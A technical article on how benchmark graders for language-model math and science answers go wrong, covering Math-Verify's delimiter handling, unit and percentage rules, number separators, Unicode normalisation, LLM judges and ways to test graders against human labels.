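*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Math-Verify wrongly rejected `\dfrac{1}{4}` when the reference was `\frac{1}{4}`, while a standard rule-based grader accepted it. This is hard to reconcile with the Qwen3 rescoring above, in which Math-Verify accepted a boxed `\left(\dfrac{1}{2}\right)` for the same kind of reference.

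The disagreement matters because Munjal and colleagues' MATH-500 scores depend heavily on the grader. The researchers count a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is correct. Switching from the standard grader to Math-Verify lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 95.2% to 89.4% and Kimi K2's from 94.2% to 88.6%, but raised Qwen3-14B's from 78.0% to 84.4%.

Missing delimiters are the most likely explanation. According to Math-Verify's documentation, the library can read LaTeX only inside dollar signs, a box or similar markers. The maintainer told a user in January 2025 that the only exceptions are boxes and simple `\frac` expressions. If neither answer had delimiters, the library could probably read the reference, `\frac{1}{4}`, but not the response, `\dfrac{1}{4}`.

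Munjal and colleagues' procedure fits this explanation. They told the instruction-tuned models to put the answer in a JSON field, and used a small language model to extract the base models' answers into JSON. The text in such a field would usually have no dollar signs, and they don't say whether they added any before running Math-Verify. JSON can also damage LaTeX because it treats the backslash as a special character. But the standard grader accepted the same answer, so the text was probably undamaged.

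In *Some wrong cases*, xiaobanni (2025), the user who had prompted the maintainer's reply, ran Math-Verify on 18 pairs of answers, first as bare LaTeX and then with dollar-sign delimiters. Adding the delimiters changed four equivalent pairs from rejected to accepted, including `\frac{x}{7}+\frac{2}{7}` and `\frac{x+2}{7}`. The test did not include `\dfrac`, so it supports the explanation but does not prove it.

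The library's version is another possible cause, since Munjal and colleagues don't report which one they used. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists version 0.9.0 as released on January 10, 2026, the same month as their paper. Hugging Face's *Releases* lists changes to boxed answers and error handling in versions 0.7.0 and 0.8.0, but nothing about `\dfrac`.

The configuration could also matter, because users can choose which kinds of expression the library looks for. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment*, for example, has it look for only LaTeX in the reference but for either LaTeX or plain expressions in the response. Running the installed version on `\frac{1}{4}` and `\dfrac{1}{4}`, each with and without dollar signs, would show whether delimiters make the difference.

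To be safe, an evaluator can wrap every extracted and reference answer in `\boxed{}` before calling the library. CAMEL-AI's code has an option that adds missing dollar signs, but it is off by default. Changing `\dfrac` to `\frac` first, as Munjal and colleagues suggest, would fix this case but not other bare LaTeX.

### When the comparison accepts too much

Symbolic equivalence checks don't account for how an answer is written, which is a problem when the question is about form. If the task is to factor *x*² − 2*x* + 1, the reference answer is (*x* − 1)², but a model that just repeats the original polynomial gets full credit because the two expressions are equal. The Qwen3 rescoring lists this same pair among the correct answers that Math-Verify recovered, but whether the answer was correct depends on what the question required.

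Questions that ask for a calculation have the same weakness. hynky1999 pointed out that if a question asks for the integral of *x* from 1 to 3, a model could answer with the unevaluated integral, and the software would evaluate it and mark the response right. The maintainer considered several ways to prevent this and concluded that they would take too much work.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses GPT-4o to judge whether two final answers match and tells it to allow only trivial simplifications. In the prompt's examples, 3245/5 doesn't count as a match for 649, but *x*² + 2*x* + 1 counts as a match for (*x* + 1)². The judge doesn't see the question, so it can't tell when the factored form is required.

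No study above measures how often this happens. The high precision that Huang, Zeng and colleagues found suggests it is rare, but they used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was equivalent to the reference, and GPT-4o may also have accepted some unfactored answers.

One solution is to label the questions that require a particular form and check the form separately from the value. Exam software already offers this. Wiris' *keep arguments unevaluated* explains that its quiz program normally simplifies a student's answer, but teachers can tell it to keep a fraction as written and then test whether it has the required form. A benchmark could start with a simple check of whether the answer to a "factor" or "simplify" question merely repeats an expression from the question.

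A loose numerical tolerance causes a different kind of false acceptance. Under the grading instructions in *CoSineVerifier* (2025), answers match if they agree after rounding to two decimal places. This rule reasonably accepts 2.909 for 32/11, but it would also accept 0.0049 for 0.0012. Both round to 0.00, although the first is about four times the second.

A relative tolerance, which grows with the size of the answer, avoids that problem but can accept wrong answers that are large whole numbers. With a tolerance of one part in 10,000, an answer of 10,001 passes when the reference is 10,000. This may explain why the grader mentioned earlier accepted answers off by one from 10,000 upwards. *Where the Verifier Fails* also describes a false acceptance that depends on the size of the answer. Graders should therefore require whole numbers to match exactly.

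A strict tolerance can also reject acceptable answers. In xiaobanni's test, Math-Verify rejected 100/3 when the reference was 33.3, and xiaobanni argued that it should have passed. The maintainer considered taking the precision from the number of decimals in the less precise answer. The idea was dropped because it could easily cause false acceptances, such as treating 0.33 as equal to 0.334 and 0.1299 as equal to 0.1. It is better to take the precision from the question. If the question asks for the nearest tenth, 33.3 is right, but if it asks for an exact value, the answer must be 100/3 or an equivalent exact form.

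Parsing errors can also cause wrong answers to be marked correct. xiaobanni found that Math-Verify read the mixed number `2\frac{1}{2}` as 2 times one half when it was inside dollar signs, so it would have marked an answer of 1 correct and 2.5 wrong. Without dollar signs, the library accepted 0.5 instead. The maintainer fixed the parsing of mixed numbers soon afterwards.

Such errors are easier to find if the grader records which comparison accepted each answer. An evaluator can then read the answers that failed the text comparison but passed a numerical or symbolic one, starting with answers to questions that require a particular form or precision.

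## Handling units, percentages and unusual characters

A grader can compare values only if it can parse the symbols around a number. One model may answer "5 cm" when the reference is 5, and another may use a minus sign that looks right on screen but that the parser doesn't recognise. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. Most of the correct responses differed from the reference in language, formatting or notation.

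Such differences are probably more common in science than in pure mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) sampled 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based grader built on Math-Verify marked only 22.2% of them correct, compared with 78.7% for a language model trained to check answers. The trained model helped most in fields such as physics and engineering, where answers take many forms. However, Gemini's verdicts aren't human labels, so some answers the rule-based grader rejected may have been wrong.

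### Deleting units or converting them

The simplest approach is to delete the units and compare the numbers. This works well when the question specifies the unit, as in "How many centimeters long is the rod?", and it doesn't penalise models that leave the unit out. But it accepts 5 cm when the answer is 5 m. It can also damage answers, because the "m" in "5m" might be a variable and "5 ft 3 in" becomes 5 and 3.

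The alternative is to convert the answer to the reference's unit before comparing the two. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) used this method to grade 12 open and closed models on medical physics calculations. In one public example, the reference answer is 1.018 centigray per monitor unit (cGy/MU), the radiation dose for each unit of a treatment machine's output. The table shows how the two methods would grade five possible answers.

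| Answer | Units deleted | Units converted |
|---|---|---|
| `1.018 cGy/MU` | right | right |
| `0.01018 Gy/MU` | wrong | right |
| `1.018 Gy/MU` | right | wrong |
| `1.018 cSv/MU` | right | wrong, if the grader keeps gray and sievert apart |
| `1.018` | right | depends on the rule for missing units |

The third answer is a hundred times too large, yet a grader that deletes units accepts it.

The fourth answer uses the sievert instead of the gray. Both reduce to joules per kilogram, but the gray measures absorbed energy, while the sievert also accounts for how harmful the radiation is. A converter that compares only base units would treat them as interchangeable, so Nusrat's grader has a rule to distinguish them. Newton-meters of torque and joules of energy need a similar rule.

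Unit conversion also requires a good parser. Nusrat's grader removes LaTeX formatting, joins groups of digits and turns superscripts into exponents. It maps spellings such as "monitor units" to names that pint, a Python library for physical quantities, can read. It also drops labels that don't affect the unit, such as the "Al" for aluminum in "2.956 mm Al". In tests, the grader accepted all 7,334 answers that gave the right value in an equivalent unit and rejected all 8,234 that gave the reference value in an incompatible unit.

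Real responses revealed problems that such tests can miss. Before finalizing the benchmark, Nusrat ran a pilot with four models and traced every failure of the three strongest by hand. The benchmark itself caused four of the failures, three of them because of how the grader read answer formats. Earlier versions of the grader had misread forms such as `17{,}273\ \text{MBq h}`, "cGy MU⁻¹" and "Gy/100 MU", and Nusrat added a permanent test for each.

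A grader that converts units also needs a rule for answers without one. It is reasonable to accept a bare number if the question names the unit and otherwise treat the answer as incomplete. Some questions leave the unit open by accident. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found one that asks how long it takes to prepare 60 potatoes if each takes about a minute and a half to peel and five seconds to cut. The answer is 95 minutes, or 5,700 seconds. A grader that converts units would accept both, but one that deletes units would accept only the one that matches the reference number. It is better to reword the question to ask for the number of minutes.

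Some researchers grade answers with a language model to avoid writing so many rules. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel et al., 2026) presents cases in which symbolic comparison fails in two popular frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, and proposes a model judge instead. Using a judge still requires a decision about how to treat units. In *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (2025), the prompt for the GPT-4.1 judge includes the note "give benefit of the doubt to units". This judge sees the two answers without the question, so it may accept a wrong unit, much as a grader that deletes units would.

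### When 50%, 50 and 0.5 are the same answer

As a number, 50% equals 0.5. Whether a bare 50 or 0.5 is also correct depends on the question.

| Question | Reference answer | `50%` | `50` | `0.5` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What percentage of the students passed? | `50` | right | right | unclear |
| What is the probability of heads? | `0.5` | right | wrong | right |
| How many students passed? | `50` | wrong | right | wrong |

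The questions about students have the same reference answer, so a grader given only the reference and the response can't treat them differently. In the percentage question, 0.5 could be a correct proportion or a wrong answer of half a percent. The prompt can prevent this ambiguity by asking for a number from 0 to 100.

Some graders accept all three forms. The comparison function in inclusionAI's AReaL has a percentage option that is on by default. In the widely copied versions of this function, the option accepts the reference number, a hundredth of it or a hundred times it. If the question is what percentage of 2,000 is 10, and the reference answer is 0.5, the function would accept 0.005, which is the right proportion, but also 50, which is wrong.

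It is safer to label each question in advance as asking for a percentage, a proportion or a plain number. For a percentage, the grader removes the percent sign and compares the numbers. For a proportion, it divides by 100 if the sign is present. For a plain number, it rejects any answer with a percent sign. The same rules should apply to `\%` and the word "percent", since models may differ in which they write.

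Labels can't fix an ambiguous question. In one example from Peter and colleagues, the question is how much more likely, as a percentage, a die is to land above 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. The probabilities are 50% and 25%. The reference answer is 25, the difference in percentage points, but 100 is also defensible because the first event is twice as likely.

A grader can also learn from its mistakes which differences matter for a given question, such as whether 1 + 3.14 is close enough to 1 + π. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) describes a grader that learns such rules from errors on 5,000 labelled examples. Rules that can safely be written as code return "correct", "incorrect" or no decision, and a language model handles the answers that no rule decides. On SCI-VerifyBench, a test of how well graders judge scientific answers, adding the coded rules raised accuracy from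 86.8% to 89.9%, compared with 60.3% for Math-Verify. Rules that can return no decision also suit units and percentages, where the two answers alone may not be enough to determine whether they match.

### Thousands separators and decimal commas

In English, 2,000 means two thousand, but in French or German it can mean two, written to three decimal places. Peter and colleagues studied the effect of such differences on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school math problems in English and ten other languages. They started with a widely used extractor from Kaggle, a data science site, which deletes commas and treats dots as decimal points. It converts "2.000" to 2, "20,00 €" to 2000 and "2 000" to 000.

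The researchers' own extractor takes the last run of digits, commas, dots and spaces in the response. It drops a final ",00" or ".00" and then deletes the remaining separators. They also converted Bengali numerals to the digits 0 to 9. The table shows scores with each extractor after they corrected errors in the questions. The Gemma and DeepSeek models have open weights, and the others are closed.

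| Model | French, Kaggle extractor | French, new extractor | Bengali, Kaggle extractor | Bengali, new extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.4% | 98.8% | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 98.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.8% | 98.0% | 44.0% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 98.4% | 92.4% | 95.6% |
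| DeepSeek V3 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 90.0% | 96.4% |

In French, GPT-5 scores 10.4 points below DeepSeek R1 with the Kaggle extractor, but the two are level with the new one. In Bengali, switching to the new extractor doesn't change GPT-5's score but adds 47.2 points to Gemma's, mostly because of the numerals. This is unusually direct evidence that a grader can treat leading closed models from different providers unequally.

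The new extractor also no longer requires the word "Answer" (or its translation) before the number. That probably explains little of the change, since no model's English score moved by more than 1.2 points.

German scores didn't change, although German also uses decimal commas. The prompts may be the reason. The German prompt clearly asks for an integer, but the French phrase "la réponse entière" can also mean "the whole answer", which may have encouraged models to add decimals or a currency symbol.

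The new extractor suits MGSM because the reference answers are whole numbers. On other benchmarks it would turn 12.5 into 125, and Peter and colleagues warn that it needs revision before it is used elsewhere. If a number contains both kinds of separator, as in 1.234,56, a more general parser can treat the last one as the decimal mark. If there is only one separator and three digits follow it, the parser has to determine which convention the response uses. It should also check whether the answer is a list or a pair of coordinates before deleting commas, because (1,234) could be either a pair or a single number.

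### How a line break spoiled the DROP benchmark

Whitespace can also keep a grader from recognising a number. The DROP benchmark asks models to find facts in a passage and then count, sort or calculate. Hugging Face's 2023 post *Open LLM Leaderboard* reports that soon after DROP was added to the leaderboard, staff noticed that most models had F1 scores below 10 out of 100. F1 here measures how many words the response and the reference share.

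The grader split each response at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars, then rewrote every piece that was a number as a decimal, so the reference answer 10 became 10.0. One model correctly answered 10 but followed it with two line breaks and the word "Passage". The grader treated the 10, the line breaks and the word as one piece, which was not a number, so it left the 10 unchanged. Later steps separated the 10 from "Passage", but it did not match 10.0.

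The evaluation also ended each response at the first full stop, which cut 12.25 to 12. None of the five models that Hugging Face and its partner Zeno examined got any decimal answers right. The same setting penalised better models for copying the layout of the examples in the prompt. After answering, they began another passage and continued until the first full stop, and the extra words lowered their F1 scores.

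When Hugging Face cut the stored responses at the first line break instead, the new scores agreed well with those from other benchmarks. But generation had stopped before the models produced some digits, and regrading couldn't recover them. Correct scores would have required rerunning more than half of the examples, and the full leaderboard update had already taken eight years of GPU time. The code also followed DROP's official grader closely, so the benchmark needed a new grader. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard.

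### What Unicode normalisation changes

The Unicode standard gives every character a code, such as U+202F. NFKC is a form of Unicode normalisation that replaces many special characters with simpler equivalents. In Python, `unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", text)` has the following effects.

| Original | After NFKC | Effect on grading |
|---|---|---|
| narrow no-break space (U+202F) | ordinary space | helps |
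| `µ`, the micro sign (U+00B5) | `μ`, the Greek letter (U+03BC) | helps: both ways of writing µm now match |
| `50%`, in wide East Asian characters | `50%` | helps |
| `−3`, with the minus sign U+2212 | unchanged | a parser that expects a hyphen may fail |
| `১২`, Bengali for 12 | unchanged | needs a separate conversion |
| zero-width space (U+200B) | unchanged | can still block a match |
| `10²` | `102` | changes the value |
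| `2½` | `21⁄2` | can look like 21 divided by 2 |
| `90º`, with an ordinal sign instead of a degree sign | `90o` | damages the unit |

NFKC therefore fixes the narrow spaces that users reported in GPT-5's output, but it can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, especially in scientific notation. For example, it changes `3.2×10⁻⁴` to `3.2×10−4`. Once the grader had converted the multiplication and minus signs, a computer algebra system would read this as 32 minus 4, or 28.

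It also does not change LaTeX commands, so `90°` and `90^\circ` remain different. *TinyV* lists such differences between Unicode symbols and LaTeX commands as one cause of false rejections.

### A safe order of operations

Superscripts and fraction characters need attention before NFKC, and most other characters can wait until afterward. The following order avoids the errors above.

1. Store the original response and work on a copy. Delete zero-width characters and replace unusual spaces with ordinary ones, but keep the line breaks, which the extractor may need.
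2. Extract the answer, then replace any line breaks inside it with spaces.
3. Rewrite superscripts as exponents, so that `10⁻⁴` becomes `10^(-4)`. Rewrite `2½` as `(2+1/2)`, and change an ordinal sign after a number to a degree sign.
4. Apply NFKC.
5. Replace the minus sign U+2212 with a hyphen, and convert numerals from other scripts.
6. Remove LaTeX formatting commands and separate the number from the unit.
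7. Interpret commas, dots and spaces according to the number convention of the response, then join groups of digits.
8. Apply the question's rule for percentages, convert the unit and compare the result with the reference answer.

The reference answer should go through the same steps, apart from extraction, with its own number convention at step 7. Step 5 should not replace every kind of dash, because that would turn the range "5–10" into a subtraction equal to −5. Saving the answer after each step makes it much easier to find the rule responsible when a correct answer is marked wrong.

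## Using a language model as the grader

A model judge can handle answer formats that nobody anticipated, whereas each rule in the last three sections handles a known one. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) gives the example of a reference answer `(-\infty,-4) \cup (-4,\infty)` and a response that says "all real numbers except -4". A language model can match these without a special rule.

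### What the judge sees and does

Luong and colleagues built a judge called AnswerAutoGrader for IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems with short answers. The judge is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a long prompt that contains the problem, the tested model's whole solution, the reference answer and instructions to grade only the final result. The judge first writes down the reference answer and the final answer it found in the solution. It then compares them, and must try to prove they are the same before concluding that they differ. The order of elements in a set doesn't matter, and an incomplete or unclear answer counts as wrong. Finally, the judge puts "Correct" or "Incorrect" in a box for a program to read.

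Using a language model as the judge avoids many notation failures because the judge does not have to convert answers into a form that computer algebra software can read. Missing dollar signs or an unusual minus sign should rarely matter. The evaluator still has to extract the judge's verdict, but it only has to handle one model's format instead of many.

Some judges can label a response invalid, as well as correct or incorrect. One is CompassVerifier, a model trained for grading, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). It is also prompted to ignore mistakes in the reasoning if the final answer is right.

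Judging open-ended quality differs from checking a short answer against a reference, because there is no single answer to compare with. Luong and colleagues also built a judge that grades proofs using a reference solution and marking guidelines, but they relied on human experts for their main proof results. When they gave five models only a problem and a proof, the most accurate model chose the correct grade from four options for 54.0% of the proofs. Much of the research on judges' biases concerns open-ended tasks, so its results may not apply to checking short answers.

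### Agreement with human graders

To test AnswerAutoGrader, human experts graded 800 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, marking 525 correct and 275 wrong. AnswerAutoGrader rejected eight of the correct solutions (1.5%) and accepted one of the wrong ones (0.4%), so it agreed with the experts on 98.9% of the solutions. Its false rejection rate was far below the 7% to 14% typical of rule-based graders. Its nine errors would lower the combined score of these solutions from 65.6% to 64.8%.

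The benchmark's design probably helped the judge. Luong and colleagues rewrote some problems to have a single short answer and specified "in degrees" when asking for an angle. A judge could make more mistakes on a benchmark with less carefully worded questions.

The judge doesn't have to be as capable as the models it grades, because it is given the reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compared model judges with human graders on 800 responses to GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro questions. The responses came from four developers' leading models, which answered without seeing the options. Given the reference answers, even Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, agreed with a human grader almost as well as a second human did.

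Judges have more trouble when two answers match only after several steps of algebra. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built SCI-VerifyBench from science and mathematics answers on which five language models had disagreed, and experts labelled the answers. GPT-5 judged 84.9% of them correctly. But on answers rewritten into equivalent forms, it was right less than half the time in mathematics and physics, where checking may require factoring or a Taylor expansion. Selecting answers that models disagreed on makes this test much harder than ordinary grading, but the results suggest that computer algebra is still useful alongside a judge.

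### Trained verifiers

Some researchers train smaller models to check answers. An early one was Omni-Judge, from *Omni-MATH* (2024), which ranked the tested models in the same order as GPT-4o did. However, this comparison can't reveal mistakes that both judges make.

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a verifier on responses selected from 191,600 that 19 models gave to 24 benchmarks. GPT-4o labelled the selected responses twice, and people checked every test label. To train the verifier to handle different formats, the researchers rewrote mathematical answers in three to five equivalent ways and varied the sentence stating the answer in more than 1,000 ways. The 7-billion-parameter xVerify correctly graded 94.9% of the mathematics responses in a test set from benchmarks not used in training, compared with 94.8% for GPT-4o and 87.7% for Math-Verify.

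Newer general models now outperform xVerify. The table shows the accuracies Zhao and colleagues report for three collections of labelled answers. Their AutoVerifier uses GPT-5.4-Mini as its judge.

| Grader | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 60.3% | 76.0% | 59.9% |
| xVerify-8B | 80.2% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 86.2% | 87.9% | 90.8% |
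| SCI-Verifier-8B | 86.3% | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| CoSineVerifier-4B, with tools | 89.7% | 91.9% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, standard prompt | 86.8% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| AutoVerifier | 89.9% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

With only a standard prompt, GPT-5.4-Mini beats xVerify by 7 to 10 points and roughly matches CompassVerifier and SCI-Verifier on most of these tests. Verifiers that can run calculations or code do a little better. Differences of a point or two are weak evidence that one verifier is better than another. Zhao and colleagues read 80 of the cases in which AutoVerifier still disagreed with the labels and found an ambiguity or a problem with the label in 53 of them.

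A judge's accuracy also depends on its prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave several judges a second prompt, adapted from xVerify's. The accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a general model, fell from 88.7% to 75.4% on VerifyBench-Hard, while SCI-Verifier's changed by less than one point. An error rate measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

### Rules first, then a judge

A common compromise is to use rules to accept clear matches and a model to recheck everything the rules reject. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) graded mathematics this way. They marked a response correct if simple rules found an answer that matched the reference. Otherwise, GPT-5.2 decided whether the response was complete, extracted its answer and compared it with the reference.

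As before, let *r* and *w* be the rules' false rejection and false acceptance rates. Let *r*′ be the share of wrongly rejected answers that the judge also rejects, and *w*′ the share of wrong answers sent to the judge that it accepts. The rates for the whole grader are then

false rejection rate = *r* × *r*′

false acceptance rate = *w* + (1 − *w*) × *w*′

The first can't be higher than *r*, and the second can't be lower than *w*, so the judge can correct false rejections, but it can't remove false acceptances and may add more.

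Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses are correct. The rules reject 80 of these and accept two of the 200 wrong ones. Only the 278 rejected responses go to the judge, so it cannot correct the two false acceptances. If the judge accepts 72 of the 80 correct answers and four of the 198 wrong ones, false rejections fall from 80 to eight, while false acceptances rise from two to six. The earlier combination of Math-Verify and general-verifier showed the same trade-off.

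This design treats providers more evenly than one that calls the judge only when a response has no answer wrapper. The evaluator can also send the judge a sample of the answers that the rules accepted, to find any that are wrong.

AutoVerifier's rules can also reject answers, and the judge can't overrule them. The rules reduced calls to the judge by 32% and corrected 149 errors that the judge alone would have made. None of their 2,665 decisions disagreed with the benchmarks' labels, but each rule had been required to add no new errors on 5,000 labelled examples. A small set of generic shortcuts made 502 decisions and introduced 15 errors. Rules that haven't been tested in a similar way are safer if they can only accept answers, because the judge can then still accept a correct answer that they miss.

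### Systematic and fluctuating errors

A judge can give different verdicts when it grades the same answer twice. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, split each error into two parts. The systematic part is the judge's average score for an answer over many runs, minus the true score. The fluctuation is one run's score minus that average. Averaging *R* independent runs divides the standard deviation of the fluctuation by √*R* but doesn't change the systematic part.

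In a study of short factual answers, one of the judges was based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It was given only the question, the reference answers and the response, and returned correct or incorrect. Measured against the verdicts of people who looked up the facts, it rejected about 20% of correct answers and accepted about 3% of wrong ones. Running it again would fix few of these errors, because only about 1.8% of its verdicts changed between two runs. Many of the false rejections occurred because the reference list omitted a correct answer. That should be less common in mathematics, where one reference value usually covers every correct answer.

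The fluctuation matters even less for a whole benchmark, because it partly averages out across questions. If 1.8% of verdicts change between runs and the changes are independent, the standard deviation of a score on 500 questions is about 0.4 points. Systematic errors don't average out. If a judge consistently rejects a notation that one provider's models tend to use, more questions or runs won't remove the error.

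Verdicts of "cannot judge" need separate treatment. In an audit of four earlier graders, Feng and colleagues found that 79% to 89% of the answers that received this verdict were correct. Counting them all as wrong would reject many correct answers, so a person should read them if there are few enough.

### Does a judge favour its own provider?

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) describes self-preference bias as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge. That study concerns open-ended tasks. A reference answer leaves less room for this bias but doesn't rule it out, especially when the judge has to find the final answer within the whole response.

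None of the agreement figures above settles whether reference-based graders favour particular models. The AnswerAutoGrader check combined responses from Gemini and o3, so it can't show whether the Gemini judge graded Gemini more leniently. But even if o3 wrote half of the 800 solutions and received all eight false rejections, its score would have been only two percentage points too low. Chen and colleagues trained verifiers from five model families partly because of this concern, but accuracy averaged over many models can't reveal a bias towards one of them.

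A possible grading bias matters more when the gap between models is small. On IMO-AnswerBench, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 80.0% and Grok 4, the best model from another provider, scored 73.1%. For unfair rejections alone to explain this gap, the judge would have had to reject about 8.6% of Grok's correct answers and none of Gemini's. That is nearly six times the overall rate in the human check, although the check did not include Grok. Gemini 2.5 Pro led o4-mini by only 0.3 points, which a very small bias could explain.

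A second judge from another provider is a practical safeguard against grading errors. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Those judges checked whether long pieces of work met listed requirements, so the overlap may differ for short answers. If it is similarly low, reading the answers on which two judges disagree would uncover many of their mistakes.

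### Convincing wrong answers

A fluent explanation can lead a judge that has no reference answer to accept a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues had three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judge DeepSeek-V3's answers to MMLU questions. The judges first saw only the question and answer, then judged again with DeepSeek's explanation included. In the second test, they rejected only 27.5% of the wrong answers they had rejected in the first. They also had less room to reason in the second test, so the explanation may not have caused the whole change.

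This result should not be applied to judges that have the reference answer. AnswerAutoGrader accepted only one of 275 wrong solutions, though they came from strong models and included full explanations. Other judges can be much less reliable even with a reference, as the earlier MATH-500 example showed. Showing the judge only the extracted answer would remove the persuasive text but bring back extraction errors. Requiring the judge to write down the final answer before comparing it with the reference, as Luong and colleagues do, is a reasonable compromise.

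### When the judge changes

A provider can update a hosted model without notice, so scores from before and after the update may not be comparable. Feng and colleagues recorded the system fingerprint, an identifier that came with each DeepSeek response, and it stayed the same throughout their main test.

They also compared DeepSeek with GPT-6.1 Terra, which gives some idea of how much a change of judge can matter. On answers that both models scored, the scores from two of the reference-based judges differed by an average of about 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale, close to the difference between two runs of DeepSeek. But Terra declined to score 8% to 13% of the answers under the reference-based prompts, while DeepSeek declined about 0.5%. If an evaluator counted those missing scores as wrong, switching to Terra could lower a model's result by several points.

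An evaluator who keeps a copy of an open-weight judge's weights avoids unannounced updates. With a hosted judge, the evaluator should record the version and grade every model in a comparison within a short period. The evaluator can check for changes by having the judge regrade a few hundred stored responses that have human labels. If its verdicts change, all the stored responses in the comparison need regrading, including those from models tested months earlier.

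## Testing the grader and measuring its effect on the ranking

An evaluator can test any grader, whether rule-based or a language model, before publishing a score. The first test uses constructed answers because they take almost no effort to produce. People can then read real responses, which takes longer but gives the grader's error rate for each provider. Finally, regrading the stored responses with a second grader shows whether the errors affect the ranking.

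### Feeding the grader known answers

The simplest way to test a grader is to rewrite each reference answer in another notation and check that the grader still accepts it. Mirzaei did this in July 2026 with the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and the 500 in MATH-500. The constructed responses gave each reference answer in a box, in six versions: unchanged, with extra spaces before LaTeX commands, with `\dfrac` in place of `\frac`, with `\left` and `\right` around parentheses, with a full stop at the end, and with an extra pair of braces. The grader accepted all 1,819 answers in every version.

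The experiment does not fully support Mirzaei's conclusion that any remaining failures in it come from the models and not from the grader. Every constructed response had a box, so the test never used the grader's rules for responses without one. No version turned a fraction into a decimal or added a unit, and GSM8K's answers are whole numbers, so they had no `\frac` to replace. The test also contained no wrong answers, so a grader that marked everything right would have passed.

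In the real runs, the grader couldn't parse up to 16% of MATH-500 answers, depending on the model and method, because the 1,024-token limit had cut off long solutions. Mirzaei also describes a scoring error that no notation test could have caught. In one method, a small model writes eight solutions and picks the best, but the analysis code ignored the pick and graded the most common answer, which raised the method's score by as much as 17 points. Mirzaei noticed only because a separate calculation gave a different figure.

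Huang and Liu (2026), in *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, ran a smaller check in November. Their grader accepted 247 of 248 forms, but 201 of the 248 were the reference answers themselves. The other 47 were rewritten forms, and the grader rejected one: `90 - (25)/(2)\pi`, when the reference was `90 - \frac{25}{2}\pi`. For 155 of the 201 problems, they tested no rewritten form. Huang and Liu interpret their result more carefully than Mirzaei, stating that the check doesn't estimate the error rate on model outputs or test for false acceptances.

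*Where the Verifier Fails* applies the same idea on a much larger scale, with 43 kinds of rewriting and 4,990 reference answers. Many of the rewritten answers are equivalent to the reference by construction, so nobody has to judge whether rejecting them is an error. The four graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these equivalent answers. Two of the graders were configurations of Math-Verify, and they disagreed on half of the pairs. The test also counted crashes separately from rejections. One grader gave no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers but accepted all the others, so its failures on correct answers all came from its parser.

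Even this test doesn't give the false rejection rate for a particular model, because models don't use all forms equally often. The rate is

*r* = *q*₁*r*₁ + *q*₂*r*₂ + …

where *q*₁ is the share of the model's correct answers written in the first form and *r*₁ is the share of those that the grader rejects. A notation test measures only the *r* terms. Suppose a grader reads 19 of 20 forms perfectly and always rejects the last. With one answer in each form, it scores 95% on the test. If one model writes 1% of its correct answers in the rejected form and another writes 30%, the false rejection rates are 1% and 30%. The format census supplies the *q* terms, so the two together give a rough prediction for each model, though only for the forms that someone has thought of.

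The test set should also include answers that the grader ought to reject. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes such a set for a model judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It contains whole numbers that are off by one, empty answers and other wrong answers, along with correct answers in several notations. The judge made three errors in 273 cases, each time by accepting an empty answer. These errors did no harm because the software marks empty answers wrong without calling the judge.

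Some groups in that set were very small, such as the six off-by-one answers for MATH. A judge that accepted a third of such answers would still reject all six about one time in eleven. With thirty cases of each kind, it would be very unlikely to reject them all.

### Reading responses without knowing whose they are

People have to read some real responses to estimate how often the grader fails on them, because constructed answers can't show this. The evaluator samples accepted and rejected responses from each provider's models, shuffles them, and removes the model names and the grader's verdicts. The readers see the question, the reference answer and the response, and decide whether the final answer is right. They may look harder for a mistake if they know the grader rejected an answer, and may expect a good or bad answer if they know the provider.

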